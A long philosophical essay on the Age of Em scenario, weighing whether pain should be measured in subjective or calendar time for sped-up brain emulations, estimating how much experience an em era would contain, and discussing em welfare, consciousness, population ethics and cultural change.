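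Some of the appeal of the one-second torture may be that it leaves the rest of the hour free. *Subjective Duration* (Lee 2013) removes this complication with a choice between two sessions of equally intense, constant pain, each lasting exactly an hour by the clock. Just before one of them, all the processing in your brain doubles in speed, so that the hour will be like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the session without the speedup, but argues that the idea behind this choice is mistaken.

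### Felt duration and judged duration

Mogensen begins by asking what subjective duration is. Felt duration, meaning how long a pain feels while it is going on, might be what matters. Subjective duration can't be a belief about how much time has passed, because a woman who is in pain for six minutes is no better off if she believes, during the pain and ever afterwards, that it lasted five. Similarly, few patients would be comforted to hear that a drug will later make a painful operation seem short in memory.

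It is hard to say what felt duration is. Mogensen cites psychologists who found that people who say that time flew have often just looked at a clock and been surprised. Other experiments suggest that feelings and beliefs about time are separate. People's sense of how quickly time passed during sounds of up to about half a minute was unrelated to their estimates of how long the sounds lasted. Mogensen concludes that we should distrust our intuitions about the importance of felt duration until we have a theory of what it is.

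*The Subjective Experience of Time* (Schukraft, 2020) offers a reason to care about subjective time that doesn't depend on a particular theory. Two people can receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain, and what matters is the pain each feels, not the voltage. If we measure intensity as the person feels it, we should arguably measure duration that way too.

Mogensen replies that the analogy supports a different conclusion. When you touch a hot stove, the duration of the burning sensation matters, rather than how long your hand was on the metal, and a clock can measure that duration. The reply weakens the analogy, since the shock and the stove are outside the mind while the sensation is inside it. But it gives no reason to prefer a wall clock to one that runs at the speed of the sufferer's brain.

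The idea of felt duration is harder to apply to ems. A kilo-em whose colleagues run at the same speed would find its own pace normal, so a feeling of slowness cannot be what makes one calendar year last a thousand years for it.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from a person's impression of how fast time is passing, and link subjective time to the speed of the brain's basic computations. A stimulant that makes thoughts race changes the impression but probably has little effect on that speed. To compare different minds, Mogensen instead looks for whatever psychological change makes time feel slow to a human, and then asks whether other minds might have more of the same thing all the time.

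### Racing thoughts

On one theory, which Mogensen calls cognitivism and credits to the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up relative to the events around us. This explains why people report that accidents seemed to happen slowly. One student's steering failed at 60 miles an hour, and the car stopped within a few seconds, but to the student "it seemed like five minutes". People think faster than usual in an emergency, so they have many more thoughts while the car is sliding, and it seems to slide slowly.

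Mogensen finds this plausible and thinks that, if it is true, felt duration does not matter in itself. Suppose two people feel equally intense pain for ten seconds, but one is thinking much faster than the other. It is hard to see why fast thinking alone should make the pain worse. It might do so indirectly, if the faster thinker uses the time to dread what comes next, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense.

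This seems right about the car crash, but it is less clear that it applies to a kilo-em. In the crash, thoughts speed up while perception apparently does not. Mogensen cites an experiment in which people in frightening free fall could not see fast-changing images any better than usual. When engineers run an em a thousand times faster, they speed up everything in its mind, including whatever produces the pain. Its thoughts therefore do not race ahead of its pain, or of the events around it if those are virtual and run at the same speed. Someone could agree with Mogensen about racing thoughts and still believe that speeding up a whole mind multiplies the pain it feels in an hour.

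Another weakness of cognitivism is that nobody has a unit for the amount of thinking a mind does, so the theory gives no clear way to compare very different minds. Mogensen likens the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. Ems would mostly avoid this problem. A kilo-em is much easier to compare with a copy running at human speed, because it can have the same thoughts in the same order and finish them in a thousandth of the time.

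### Counting frames

On another theory, conscious experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it takes up more of them. People sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards under constant light, as wheels do in films, which suggests that the visual system samples a scene at intervals. Mogensen also describes an experiment by Michael Herzog and colleagues, who showed people a stream of lines with small sideways shifts. Two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. When three shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two cancelled but the third did not, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. The brain seems to process visual information in blocks of about 450 milliseconds, although some researchers doubt that experience comes in frames.

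The theory might also apply to animals. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, and pied flycatchers at 146. Schukraft uses such evidence to estimate that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many subjective moments per second as humans do.

Supporters of subjective time can appeal to the number of frames in an experience. If a kilo-em has a thousand times as many frames as a human in an hour of clock time, and each frame of pain is equally bad, then an hour of pain is a thousand times worse for the kilo-em.

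Mogensen objects that a frame cannot be the basic unit of pain, because a mind with no frames seems possible. Suppose such a mind has continuous experience and is in pain for eight hours between two periods of unconsciousness. If we count the whole pain as one long frame, it is no worse than a pain that lasts one second. If we count infinitely many frames, the one-second pain has infinitely many too. If we say the number of frames is undefined, we cannot compare this mind's pain with anyone else's.

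Counting the steps of the computer that runs an em would not help much, because engineers choose the size of those steps. A programmer could halve it without the em noticing any difference, yet if each step counted as a unit of pain, the em's suffering would double. The frames to count would have to be frames of experience, and nobody knows how to find those in a brain or a program.

Mogensen considers two other reasons why having more frames might make a pain worse. One is that a mind with more frames could feel finer detail. Suppose a pain switches rapidly between intensities of 2 and 8, and a mind with few frames feels only the average, 5. If the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, the pain has a badness of 25 for that mind and an average badness of 34 for a mind that feels each switch. But a pain that stays at 5 has a badness of 25 however many frames the mind has.

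The other reason depends on gaps. Perhaps we are unconscious for a moment between frames without noticing. If time feels slow when the frames come closer together, then more of each minute contains pain, and this would certainly be worse. The effect has a limit, though, because the gaps cannot shrink below zero. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y, the most that closing the gaps can do is multiply the pain by

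(x + y) ÷ x = 1 + y/x

If frames and gaps are equally long, the limit is two. For a limit of 1,000, the gaps would have to be 999 times as long as the frames, and a person awake for 16 hours would be conscious for less than a minute of that time. For a limit of one million, the person would be conscious for about 0.06 seconds.

Even this limit is too high for ems, because it assumes that only the gaps shrink, whereas speeding up an em would shrink the frames too. Suppose a human brain has frames of 50 milliseconds separated by gaps of 50 milliseconds. A kilo-em would have frames and gaps of 50 microseconds. It would still be conscious half the time, so an hour on the clock would contain as much pain for the kilo-em as for the human. As Mogensen points out, the gap theory also measures pain in clock time, and only corrects a mistake about how much of that time contains pain.

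*Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* is Mogensen's plain summary of an earlier version of the paper. In the comments, a reader asks what would happen if frames took no time. Adding up their durations would always give zero, even for agony, so we would have to count the frames instead, and a kilo-em would get the full factor of 1,000. Mogensen calls this an interesting objection that needs more thought. The objection only works if experiences are instantaneous, though, and the reader points out that even a neuron takes time to fire.

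### Whether lives that feel the same are equally good

None of this answers the argument about Simone, which assumes only that if two lives feel the same from the inside, they are equally good as far as feeling goes. That argument doesn't depend on any theory of felt duration. Mogensen asks what it means for two experiences to feel the same when both take time.

A person who has been in pain for one minute, with false memories of five earlier minutes of pain, may end up feeling just like someone who has suffered for six, but has suffered less. So we have to compare two experiences all the way through, not just at the end, which means deciding which moments of one to match with which moments of the other.

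Suppose one run of Simone's life takes 80 years and another takes one year. After six months by the clock, one copy of Simone is a baby and the other is 40, so their experiences are very different. Their experiences match exactly if we compare the copies at the same subjective age, but that comparison assumes that subjective time is the right measure, which the argument was supposed to prove. Mogensen admits that comparing by the clock would be just as unfair to those who think subjective time is the right measure.

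One response is to count two experiences as feeling the same if there is any way to pair their moments so that the subject could never tell a moment from its partner. Mogensen replies with the case of a very simple mind that exists for one second, feels a steady pain throughout, and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. A second mind is just like it but exists for two seconds. We can pair each moment t in the shorter pain with the moment 2t in the longer one. No moment feels any different from its partner, so the two pains feel the same by this test, even though the two-second pain is surely worse.

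In *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, Pruss (2016) starts from a similar puzzle but draws a different conclusion. Alice lives for an hour, with steady pleasure throughout. Bob has the same hour twice. Chuck has Bob's two hours of experience at double speed, so he lives for only an hour, like Alice. If the same experiences are equally good at any speed, Chuck's life is as good as Bob's. But at every moment of the hour, Chuck's pleasure is exactly like Alice's, so his life also seems only as good as hers. Bob's life would then be no better than Alice's, although he has twice as much of the same pleasure.

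Pruss resolves the contradiction by concluding that pleasure and pain cannot be continuous. If they come in a finite number of pieces, Chuck has twice as many pieces as Alice, and the contradiction disappears. Mogensen's counterexample disappears too, because a two-second pain would have more pieces than a one-second pain. But this is a lot to conclude from a puzzle about value, since whether experience is continuous seems to be a question about minds. A person could also avoid the contradiction with a more modest claim, by denying that Bob's life and Chuck's are equally good.

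Lee accepts the strange result instead. On Lee's view, the stream of consciousness is a series of brief experiences, each of which can present a short stretch of time all at once. A longer experience has no feeling beyond those in the series. If so, a steady pain that lasts fifteen minutes feels the same as one that lasts five, apart from any thoughts the sufferer has about how long it has lasted. Combined with Vacchablogga's rule, this would make the two pains equally bad, which hardly anyone will believe. Lee acknowledges the difficulty and warns that if we can't measure amounts of pleasure and pain, almost every theory of what matters is in trouble.

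Mogensen's two pains show that two experiences can feel the same from moment to moment without being equally bad, but not that calendar time is the right measure. The two minds run at the same speed, so the one that exists for two seconds has twice as much mental activity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who connect subjective time to the speed of the brain's computations, could agree that its pain is worse, because it also lasts twice as long in subjective time. A fairer test would run the same mind at half speed, so that two seconds contained as much activity as one second did before. It is much less obvious that this pain would be worse. The test is a smaller version of the Simone case, so intuitions about it are unlikely to settle the argument.

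### The same events at different speeds

Another possible defence of the Simone argument is that all the runs carry out the same computation. The standard theory of computation defines a computation as a series of steps, without specifying how long they take. If a mind is a computation, perhaps the duration of the steps makes no difference to what the mind's experiences are like or how good they are.

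Mogensen thinks this is a mistake, because a theory of mind can leave out timing even if timing matters to minds. A list of the stations on a railway line doesn't include the length of the journey, but the journey still takes time and the passengers may care how much. Philosophers who believe that the mind is a computation already add assumptions about timing when they want their models to match real brains.

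*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious, including one about physical time. It describes a proposal that in some kinds of computing, a system does the task correctly only if it does it at the right time. If consciousness depends on the relative timing of events in the brain, a speedup preserves that timing. But if consciousness needs particular lengths of physical time, a kilo-em might have different experiences from a human, or none, and the comparison with Simone would fail regardless of how we value her life.

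We can also restate the argument without mentioning computation. Imagine two brains that go through the same physical events in the same order, but in one the signals travel twice as fast and the pauses between them are half as long. Many people would still say that the two brains suffer equally. Mogensen's reply would be similar, since a list of events in order also leaves out how long they take. But this version makes it easier to see that someone who prefers clock time has to believe the slow brain's pain is worse only because it spends longer in each state. Every signal and every thought in the slow brain has a counterpart in the fast one.

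The case of a paused em tests whether subjective time is what counts morally. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller asking what happens if we pause a computation for 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Most people would probably deny that an em paused during a headache has a headache for 1,000 years. It seems to feel nothing until someone restarts it.

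An em can be run slowly by pausing it very briefly between steps. A reader of Mogensen's summary points out that lowering a chip's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals themselves, and thinks this wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. Suppose a computer fast enough for a kilo-em runs an em at human speed by working for one microsecond and then waiting for 999. If the em feels nothing during the waits, an hour-long headache contains only 3.6 seconds of pain. The same headache would last 3.6 seconds for a kilo-em on that computer, so the two headaches are equally bad even by clock time. If the em does feel pain during the waits, Mogensen's side has to explain why it would feel pain during a wait of 999 microseconds but not during a wait of a thousand years.

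This is a serious problem for the calendar measure, but it doesn't arise with every way of speeding up an em. An owner can also divide the em's neurons among more processors. The computer then spends less time actively producing the headache, so someone who measures pain by the clock can still say there is less of it.

Mogensen presents the paper as a challenge to people who think subjective time is what counts morally, and does not claim to have proved them wrong. They can no longer rely on the claim that a fast life and a slow life feel the same, so they need to explain why pain should be measured by the amount of mental activity, or by something else that a speedup preserves. Nobody has done this convincingly yet, although the pausing cases suggest that people who measure pain by clock time need to justify their measure just as much.

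### A kilo-em's calendar year

The two measures give very different answers for a kilo-em, even before anyone adds up the welfare of a whole population.

| Case | Measured in subjective time | Measured in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| A kilo-em is in mild pain for a calendar year | 1,000 years of pain | 1 year of pain |
| A kilo-em has a headache that seems to last an hour | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |
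| A doctor takes a calendar minute to treat a kilo-em's pain | almost 17 hours | 1 minute |
| A retired em at a thousandth of human speed enjoys a calendar year | under 9 hours of enjoyment | 1 year of enjoyment |

If calendar time is what counts morally, there are odd consequences for how owners should run their ems. An employer could make a miserable job a thousand times less bad by running the worker a thousand times faster, although the worker would feel every minute of it as before. A kind owner would slow ems down for holidays. Running an em at a thousandth of human speed would make a pleasant afternoon a thousand times more valuable, with memory as the only extra cost, even though the em wouldn't notice any difference.

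Subjective time gives fast minds a strong claim on everyone else's help. If a doctor could spare either a human a full day of pain or a kilo-em two calendar minutes of equally intense pain, the doctor should help the kilo-em first, because it would experience those two minutes as about 33 hours.

Someone who is unsure could give some weight to both measures. Schukraft put the chance of morally relevant differences in subjective time between animal species at about 70%, while Mogensen suggests 10 to 30% and adds that this view is not very stable. These figures are about animals, and Schukraft's includes doubt about whether animals' speeds differ at all, whereas an em's speed would not be in doubt. If someone gives subjective time a 20% chance of being the right measure for ems and calendar time 80%, the kilo-em's year is worth 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1, or about 200 human years.

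That result seems to support step 5, but it depends on a choice of unit. The calculation assumes that a human year has the same value on both measures. We could instead assume this of the kilo-em's year. A human year would then be worth a thousandth of a kilo-em's year if subjective time is right and the same as a kilo-em's year if calendar time is right, which averages out at 0.8 of a kilo-em's year. That makes the kilo-em's year worth only 1.25 human years. Starting from the human year seems natural to us because we know what our own pain is like, but a kilo-em could give the same reason for starting from its own year.

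If Lee is right, a kilo-em's year may contain no definite amount of pleasure or pain, and neither measure would give the correct figure. The em would look back on what seemed like a thousand years, but Lee does not think this impression is enough to make the pain worse.

Mogensen's argument also covers only experiences that feel good or bad. Many people think a life can go well in other ways, such as through friendships, knowledge or worthwhile work, and measuring all of these by calendar time is much less plausible. A kilo-em that writes a good book in a calendar afternoon has written a whole book. If its owner erased it a calendar week early, it would lose 19 subjective years. On the calendar measure, the pleasure in those years might be worth only as much as a week of a human's pleasure, but the em would still have lost all the books it could have written in that time.

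## How much experience the era would contain

Ten calendar months would last about eight centuries for a kilo-em, whether there is one such em or a trillion of them. To find how much experience the whole era would contain, we have to add up the lives of all the ems:

total subjective years = calendar years × number of ems × average speedup

### Fast minds and many minds

Speed is in the formula, but making ems faster adds nothing to the total unless someone also buys more hardware. Since cost is proportional to speed, one kilo-em uses the hardware of a thousand human-speed ems. In a calendar year, the kilo-em would live through 1,000 subjective years and the slower ems through one year each, which also adds up to 1,000. If we measure hardware by the number of human-speed ems it could run, the formula becomes simpler:

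total subjective years = calendar years × hardware

Speed still affects how the years are divided among minds. A kilo-em that learned Portuguese in its first subjective year could use it for decades. The thousand slower ems might all start from the same memories, but each would get only one more year, and none would remember what the others did.

People who measure experience in subjective time usually accept this equivalence. In the forum discussion *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), Brian Tomasik says that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly a computer runs them. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively take the same view in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023).

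The equivalence no longer holds under the calendar measure, which Mogensen considers more plausible than it first appears. The table shows three ways to use the same processing power for a calendar year.

| Use of the hardware | Total in subjective time | Total in calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| One em at 1,000 times human speed | 1,000 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 ems at human speed | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
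| 1,000,000 ems at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

The million slow ems would need far more memory, so in practice they would cost more than the others. But even the first two rows differ a thousandfold when experience is measured in calendar time. Someone who wanted to maximize pleasant experience by that measure would think an economy of kilo-ems very wasteful and want to slow everyone down. Someone who measured it in subjective time would want more hardware and would not mind how fast it ran the ems.

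### Adding up the years

Hanson roughly estimates the em population from the sizes of past communities. In *Brain emulation economies*, he puts forager bands at 20 to 50 people, farming villages at 500 to 2,000, and modern metropolitan areas at 100,000 to ten million. Each size is roughly the square of the one before, and squaring once more gives a community of about a trillion ems.

This is weak evidence, since the pattern has only two steps and no obvious reason to continue. The pattern also predicts the size of a community, not of the world's population, though Hanson expects most ems to live in a few huge cities or perhaps just one. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives larger figures, describing up to a thousand clans, each made up of possibly billions or trillions of copies of one person. That allows for up to a quadrillion ems.

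Suppose the population reaches a trillion at the end of the era, having doubled every month, and that every em runs constantly at 1,000 times human speed. All of these are assumptions. With steady doubling, the total is almost the same as if the final population had existed for 1.44 months, or 0.12 years:

1 trillion ems × 0.12 years × 1,000 = 120 trillion subjective years

Fabiano and Clare (2023) estimate in *The scope of human experience* that humans have lived about 3.7 trillion years in total. They multiply the number of births in each of twelve periods by life expectancy at the time, and include the years that people now alive can still expect to live. With lower prehistoric life expectancies, their total falls to 2.5 trillion. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *the funnel of human experience* (2018) gets 1.65 trillion by adding up the population in each year since 50,000 BC. On these assumptions,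 the em era would contain roughly 30 to 70 times as much experience as all of human history.

Half of that experience would come in the last month, and seven-eighths in the last three. If the final population is fixed at a trillion, the total would therefore be almost the same whether the era lasted one year or two, because the first year of a two-year era would contribute only about 0.025% of it. Human experience is also concentrated in recent centuries. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog, half of it has happened since 1309.

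If we fix the starting point instead, the amount of experience depends heavily on how long the era lasts. For the next table, we assume that the em economy begins with enough hardware to run ten billion ems at human speed, and that the amount of hardware doubles every month. The last column uses the estimate of 3.7 trillion human years.

| Length of era | Total subjective years | Compared with human history |
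|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 37 billion | 1% |
| 10 months | 1.2 trillion | a third |
| 12 months | 4.9 trillion | 1.3 times |
| 24 months | 20,000 trillion | about 5,500 times |

The speed of the ems affects the estimate of 120 trillion years, which starts from a number of minds, but not this table, which starts from hardware. *The Age of Em*'s chapter *Variations* puts the typical speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, which would give a trillion ems between 30 and 480 trillion years of experience. The chapter also predicts that computing will get cheaper during the era, so that the population, weighted by speed, grows faster than the economy. If this weighted population quadrupled every month, the last month would contain three-quarters of the era's experience.

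Slower economic growth would increase the total. If each doubling took a year, ten doublings would contain about 15 trillion subjective years instead of 1.2 trillion, because the hardware at each stage would run for twelve times as long. If ems slowed down to match the economy, a typical em might still experience only a thousand years, but the same hardware could support many more ems.

Energy rules out some of the larger totals, at least on Earth. A human brain uses about 20 watts. A trillion kilo-ems would do as much thinking as a quadrillion human brains, so at the same efficiency they would need 2 × 10^16 watts, a tenth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. By its end, the 24-month era in the table would need 17 times that sunlight. Hanson expects ems to need much less energy than brains do. But today's hardware would need an estimated 4 megawatts per human-speed em, and at that rate even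 the ten billion ems at the start would use a fifth of the sunlight.

On Hanson's assumptions, it is therefore quite possible that the era would contain about as much experience as humans have had so far, and many times more would not be surprising. But three doublings more or fewer would change the total by a factor of about eight, and nobody can forecast the number of doublings that precisely.

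### Whether ems would have good lives

The larger the total, the more it matters whether the experience is pleasant. If 1% of 120 trillion years were agony, there would be 1.2 trillion years of agony, about a third as long as all human lives put together.

Hanson expects most ems to be poor and to work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. But according to his chapter summaries, even poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness, grime or unexpected death, and they would spend their leisure in beautiful, comfortable virtual worlds. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson says low status would hurt less in a society where almost everyone was poor. He also expects employers to copy very productive people, who tend to be happier than average. He concludes that the em world would do well if we judge it by how many creatures find their lives worth living.

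Copying makes it harder to tell how good those lives are. Slate Star Codex describes an em who goes on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holidays and starts work in a good mood. If we asked the copies how their lives had gone, they would mostly describe the holidays. But the em and its copies live through a thousand days of work for each day of holiday, so 99.9% of their experience is work.

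Caplan thinks Hanson's picture is far too cheerful. He says that even if ems need not suffer hunger or pain, their owners can still threaten them with both, and the best way to make a threat credible is to carry it out. Hanson argues in the book that employers rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people well in advanced industrial jobs. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if their employers hurt them. Where workers could not quit, as in the slave labour systems of Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, their masters used pain freely, and even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution.

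Caplan is right that the behaviour of today's employers is poor evidence about owners whose workers cannot leave. Hanson also argues that slavery would bring little profit because wages would be so low. That removes saving on wages as a reason to own slaves, but an owner might still use pain to get more work from the same hardware.

Another of Caplan's arguments weakens this one. He expects employers to copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. An owner who can make a million copies of someone like that has little need to threaten them. Cruelty would be more likely where a job needed a rare skill and everyone who had it was unwilling to do the work. It would also be likely after someone stole a copy of a mind. Hanson expects most ems to fear that a thief will torture or enslave a stolen copy of them, and a thief could run as many copies as the available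 hardware allowed.

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex worries about a different kind of control. Hanson allows for limited adjustments to em minds, similar to the effects of psychiatric drugs. Alexander expects employers to use these adjustments to keep workers permanently on something like a perfect stimulant, and perhaps to take control of their brains' reward centres. Workers might then think only about their work and enjoy it very much. Alexander finds this horrifying, though it could be an excellent outcome if only pleasure matters.

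Asking the ems would not settle the matter. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent may fail to protect even minds as clever as a human adult, because an unusually compliant individual could be copied to create an enormous exploited underclass. They think we should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of being created. This makes Hanson's test, whether ems find their lives worth living, less convincing, especially since employers choose which ems to copy.

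### If ems are not conscious

All of these totals depend on ems having experiences. If they have none, the total is zero, however many ems there are. Caplan says their lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if they were conscious, but he sees no reason why simulations would be conscious.

An em's own testimony would do little to show whether it was conscious. Hanson told Gizmodo that a good enough em would argue for its own consciousness as well as the original person could. But any model that reproduced the person's behaviour would make the same arguments, whether or not it felt anything. Bostrom and Shulman think that sufficiently accurate emulations would be conscious, because consciousness requires the right computational structures and processes, not biological neurons. Many philosophers of mind share this view, but nobody has shown it to be true.

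Someone unsure whether ems are conscious can multiply the total by the probability that they are. At 10%, the trillion kilo-ems would have an expected 12 trillion years of experience, still more than three times the human total. This is a reason to take their welfare seriously, though the actual amount would presumably be close to either 120 trillion years or zero.

Employers might also prefer unconscious workers. Tom West, a commenter at Econlib, argues that anyone who could emulate a brain would know enough to remove self-awareness and keep the intellect, so employers would have nobody to motivate or frighten. Hanson replies that we know of no part of the brain that could be cut out to remove self-awareness while leaving the rest working. He assumes in his scenario that engineers can copy brains long before they understand them, which supports his reply.

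### Three views of population ethics

Suppose ems are conscious and most of their lives are just barely worth living. Whether it is good to create trillions of such lives then depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people.

On the total view, we add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and a larger sum is better. This view is the most favourable to the em era. If an average em year were worth only a twentieth of an average human year, 120 trillion em years would still be worth more than all the human years so far. Many philosophers regard this kind of result as an objection to the total view. Derek Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the view's implication that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

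A reader quoted at Astral Codex Ten thinks the conclusion seems repugnant only because we picture those lives as worse than they are. Evolution has made people want to stay alive even under great duress, so someone on the edge of suicide is probably well below the point where life stops being good. A life just above that point might be fairly decent. This argument makes the total view easier to accept, but it also counts against Hanson's optimism, because if people want to go on living even when their lives are bad, an em's wish to keep running is not good evidence that its life is worth living.

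On the average view, what matters is welfare per person, so extra people improve the world only if they are better off than average. Trillions of ems could then make the world worse even if every one of them was glad to exist. The result also depends on how we count people. Suppose spurs, the short-lived copies that do most em work, live half of the 120 trillion years, in lives of two subjective hours each. There would be about 260 quadrillion of them. If each is a separate person, nearly everyone who ever exists lives for only two hours, and average welfare per lifetime falls sharply. If a spur is just an episode in the life of the em it was copied from, as Hanson expects ems to see it, the average em might have a longer and better life than the average human. Averaging over years instead of lives would avoid this problem, and the era would then raise the average if a typical em year was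 better than a typical human one.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Most ems would never have existed without the em economy, so on this view creating them does not benefit them, however much they enjoy their lives. Many people who hold the view still think it is wrong to create a miserable life. For them, the ems' welfare could count against the era but not for it, so any case for the era would have to rest on its effects on humans, who would lose their jobs but collectively grow very rich.

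Bostrom and Shulman think that emulation can count as survival, much as waking from a coma does. If every later copy is also the original person, the era gives about a thousand existing people an average of 120 billion more years each, rather than creating trillions of new people. On a person-affecting view, this could be an enormous benefit to them, though a strange one, because no single stream of memory would contain more than a tiny part of those years.

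### What near-identical copies add

Because ems would be copied from only about a thousand people, many would have very similar experiences. Perhaps a million copies of the same accountant doing similar work are worth less than a million different people. If two copies had exactly the same experience at the same time, it is unclear whether there would be two experiences or one.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same state produce two experiences. He calls this view Duplication, and the view that they produce only one Unification. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would create no more pain, and torturing a person would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, every possible human brain state probably does exist somewhere, so under Unification nothing we do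 could add any experience to the world.

This appeal to infinity is less decisive than it looks, because Duplication implies that such a universe already contains infinitely many copies of each pain, and it is hard to say how one more would increase the total. The simple torture case is more convincing, because most people would not feel better about torturing someone after learning that the victim had an exact duplicate in a distant galaxy.

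Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. In a universe that contains every possible observation, many observers correctly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and a few get 3.1 because something has gone wrong. We trust our reading because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, the correct readings would no longer outnumber the wrong ones.

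The choice between these views would matter little for most ems. Unification merges only experiences that are exactly alike, and two copies of an accountant would differ as soon as they opened different files. The choice would matter if an owner ran copies in lockstep, with identical inputs. A thousand human-speed ems run this way for a year would have 1,000 years of experience under Duplication but only one under Unification. A kilo-em on the same hardware could have 1,000 different years of experience under either view.

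Duplication also makes the total depend on engineering details that the ems could not notice. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer in two and insulating the halves from each other, until two separate computers run the same mind. The second experience appears once the halves can work independently. If engineers duplicate each small component but immediately rejoin the outputs, there is still only one experience. Hanson expects em hardware to tolerate faults, which could be done by running a whole program twice and comparing the results. An em on such a machine would have all its experiences twice, but it would have them only once on a machine that duplicated just the individual components, even if both machines used the same amount of hardware.

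In intermediate cases, the number of experiences might be fractional. Bostrom considers a computer whose unreliable components happen to give all the right outputs, and suggests that it might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind. He means that there would be less of the experience, not that it would be fainter, since it would feel the same to the mind having it.

Bostrom and Shulman claim only that two identical runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one, which need not be twice as valuable. For pain, it is natural to think that two runs are also twice as bad, because the thousandth copy in agony needs help as much as the first. But someone who values discovery, art or variety could reasonably care less about the thousandth copy of an em writing the same poem. That person might accept the full 120 trillion years as a measure of how much the ems could suffer, and still think the good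 in those years was worth much less than the good in the same number of years lived by trillions of different people.

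## Whether a few calendar years could be a historical age

A trillion ems could together live through 120 trillion years in which little happened. Historians don't rank periods by how many years of life they contain, and neither does Hanson. According to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, he told a seminar that the three most disruptive transitions in history were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and suggested ems as a source of the next one. Those transitions began ways of life that lasted for centuries or much longer, whereas an em era might last only a few calendar years.

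A short period can matter. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europeans in about five years. To judge an em era, we need to know how much would change for the ems, how much the era would shape what came next, and how it would affect humans.

People may also respect a civilisation less for being brief. In Andy Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson compares two civilisations with the same total number of people. One has about 100,000 people at a time and lasts until a trillion have lived, while the other is far more crowded and lasts only ten generations. Hanson thinks the long, sparse civilisation seems noble to us and the short, crowded one seems selfish and crude. An em era with a trillion inhabitants and time for about ten successive careers would resemble the short, crowded one.

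### Two clocks for cultural change

Hanson says ten subjective centuries are enough for a whole age of cultural change. That assumes cultural change depends on how much time people experience. But Hanson also measures change in economic doublings, and the two measures give different results.

Suppose culture changes with the economy. World output doubled about three times between 1750 and 1900, just over five times in the twentieth century, and a little more than once since. Ten em doublings would therefore bring about as much change as the whole industrial era so far, but each em would see only a small part of it. With monthly doublings, a kilo-em would see as much change in a subjective century as we see in about 18 years. If half of the ten doublings came from making more ems rather than innovation, the whole era would bring only about as much change as the twentieth century.

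The farming era better shows how a thousand years of lived time can transform a culture even if the economy hardly grows. Hanson estimates that the world economy roughly doubled once between 600 and 1600. In that millennium, Islam began in Arabia and spread as far as Indonesia, and spoken Latin turned into French, Spanish and Italian.

Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* leans towards the economic clock. He expects every sort of change to be faster among digital minds, and sees no reason why their norms would drift at a very different natural rate relative to that pace. If this is taken literally, em norms would drift about as far in one doubling as ours do in 15 years. Over ten doublings, they would drift about as far as ours have since the 1870s, which is a long way but well short of a millennium's drift.

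Caplan thinks people change less than Hanson supposes, whether time is measured by the calendar or by subjective experience. He writes at Econlib that human nature is largely constant, and that he finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as those in modern fiction. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that little in the book depends on this, and points to how much working life has varied. Between 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. Both observations can be true, since someone who works half those hours can still understand Othello's jealousy.

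Hanson's description of the era also contains less history than his remark about ten centuries suggests. He told Fitch that he was describing the new era's equilibrium, the way of life it settles into, and not the transition. His chapter summaries list only a few trends across those ten centuries: the economy and the em population grow, computing gets cheaper, and typical speeds rise and then fall. Hanson makes a stronger case that em life would differ from ours than that it would change during the era.

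### What would slow em culture down or speed it up

Human cultures change partly because each generation grows up in a world its parents have altered. Ems would mostly lack this source of change. Hanson expects em children to be rare. He told Fitch that, after the earliest ems, most would remember a young childhood, perhaps a human one, followed by a long life as an em. A child scanned in the era's eighth month would have grown up in nearly the same human world as one scanned in the first. New ems could therefore keep arriving with much the same upbringing, even though more than 500 subjective years separated the two scans.

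Most ems would also be old, and Hanson expects older ems to prefer peace to excitement and have stronger attachments. He told Fitch that they would probably be less creative than people today, because large organisations reward workers who fit in. The short-lived copies that do most of the work would contribute even less to cultural change, since a copy that exists for an hour has little time to start a custom, and nobody remembers what it learned.

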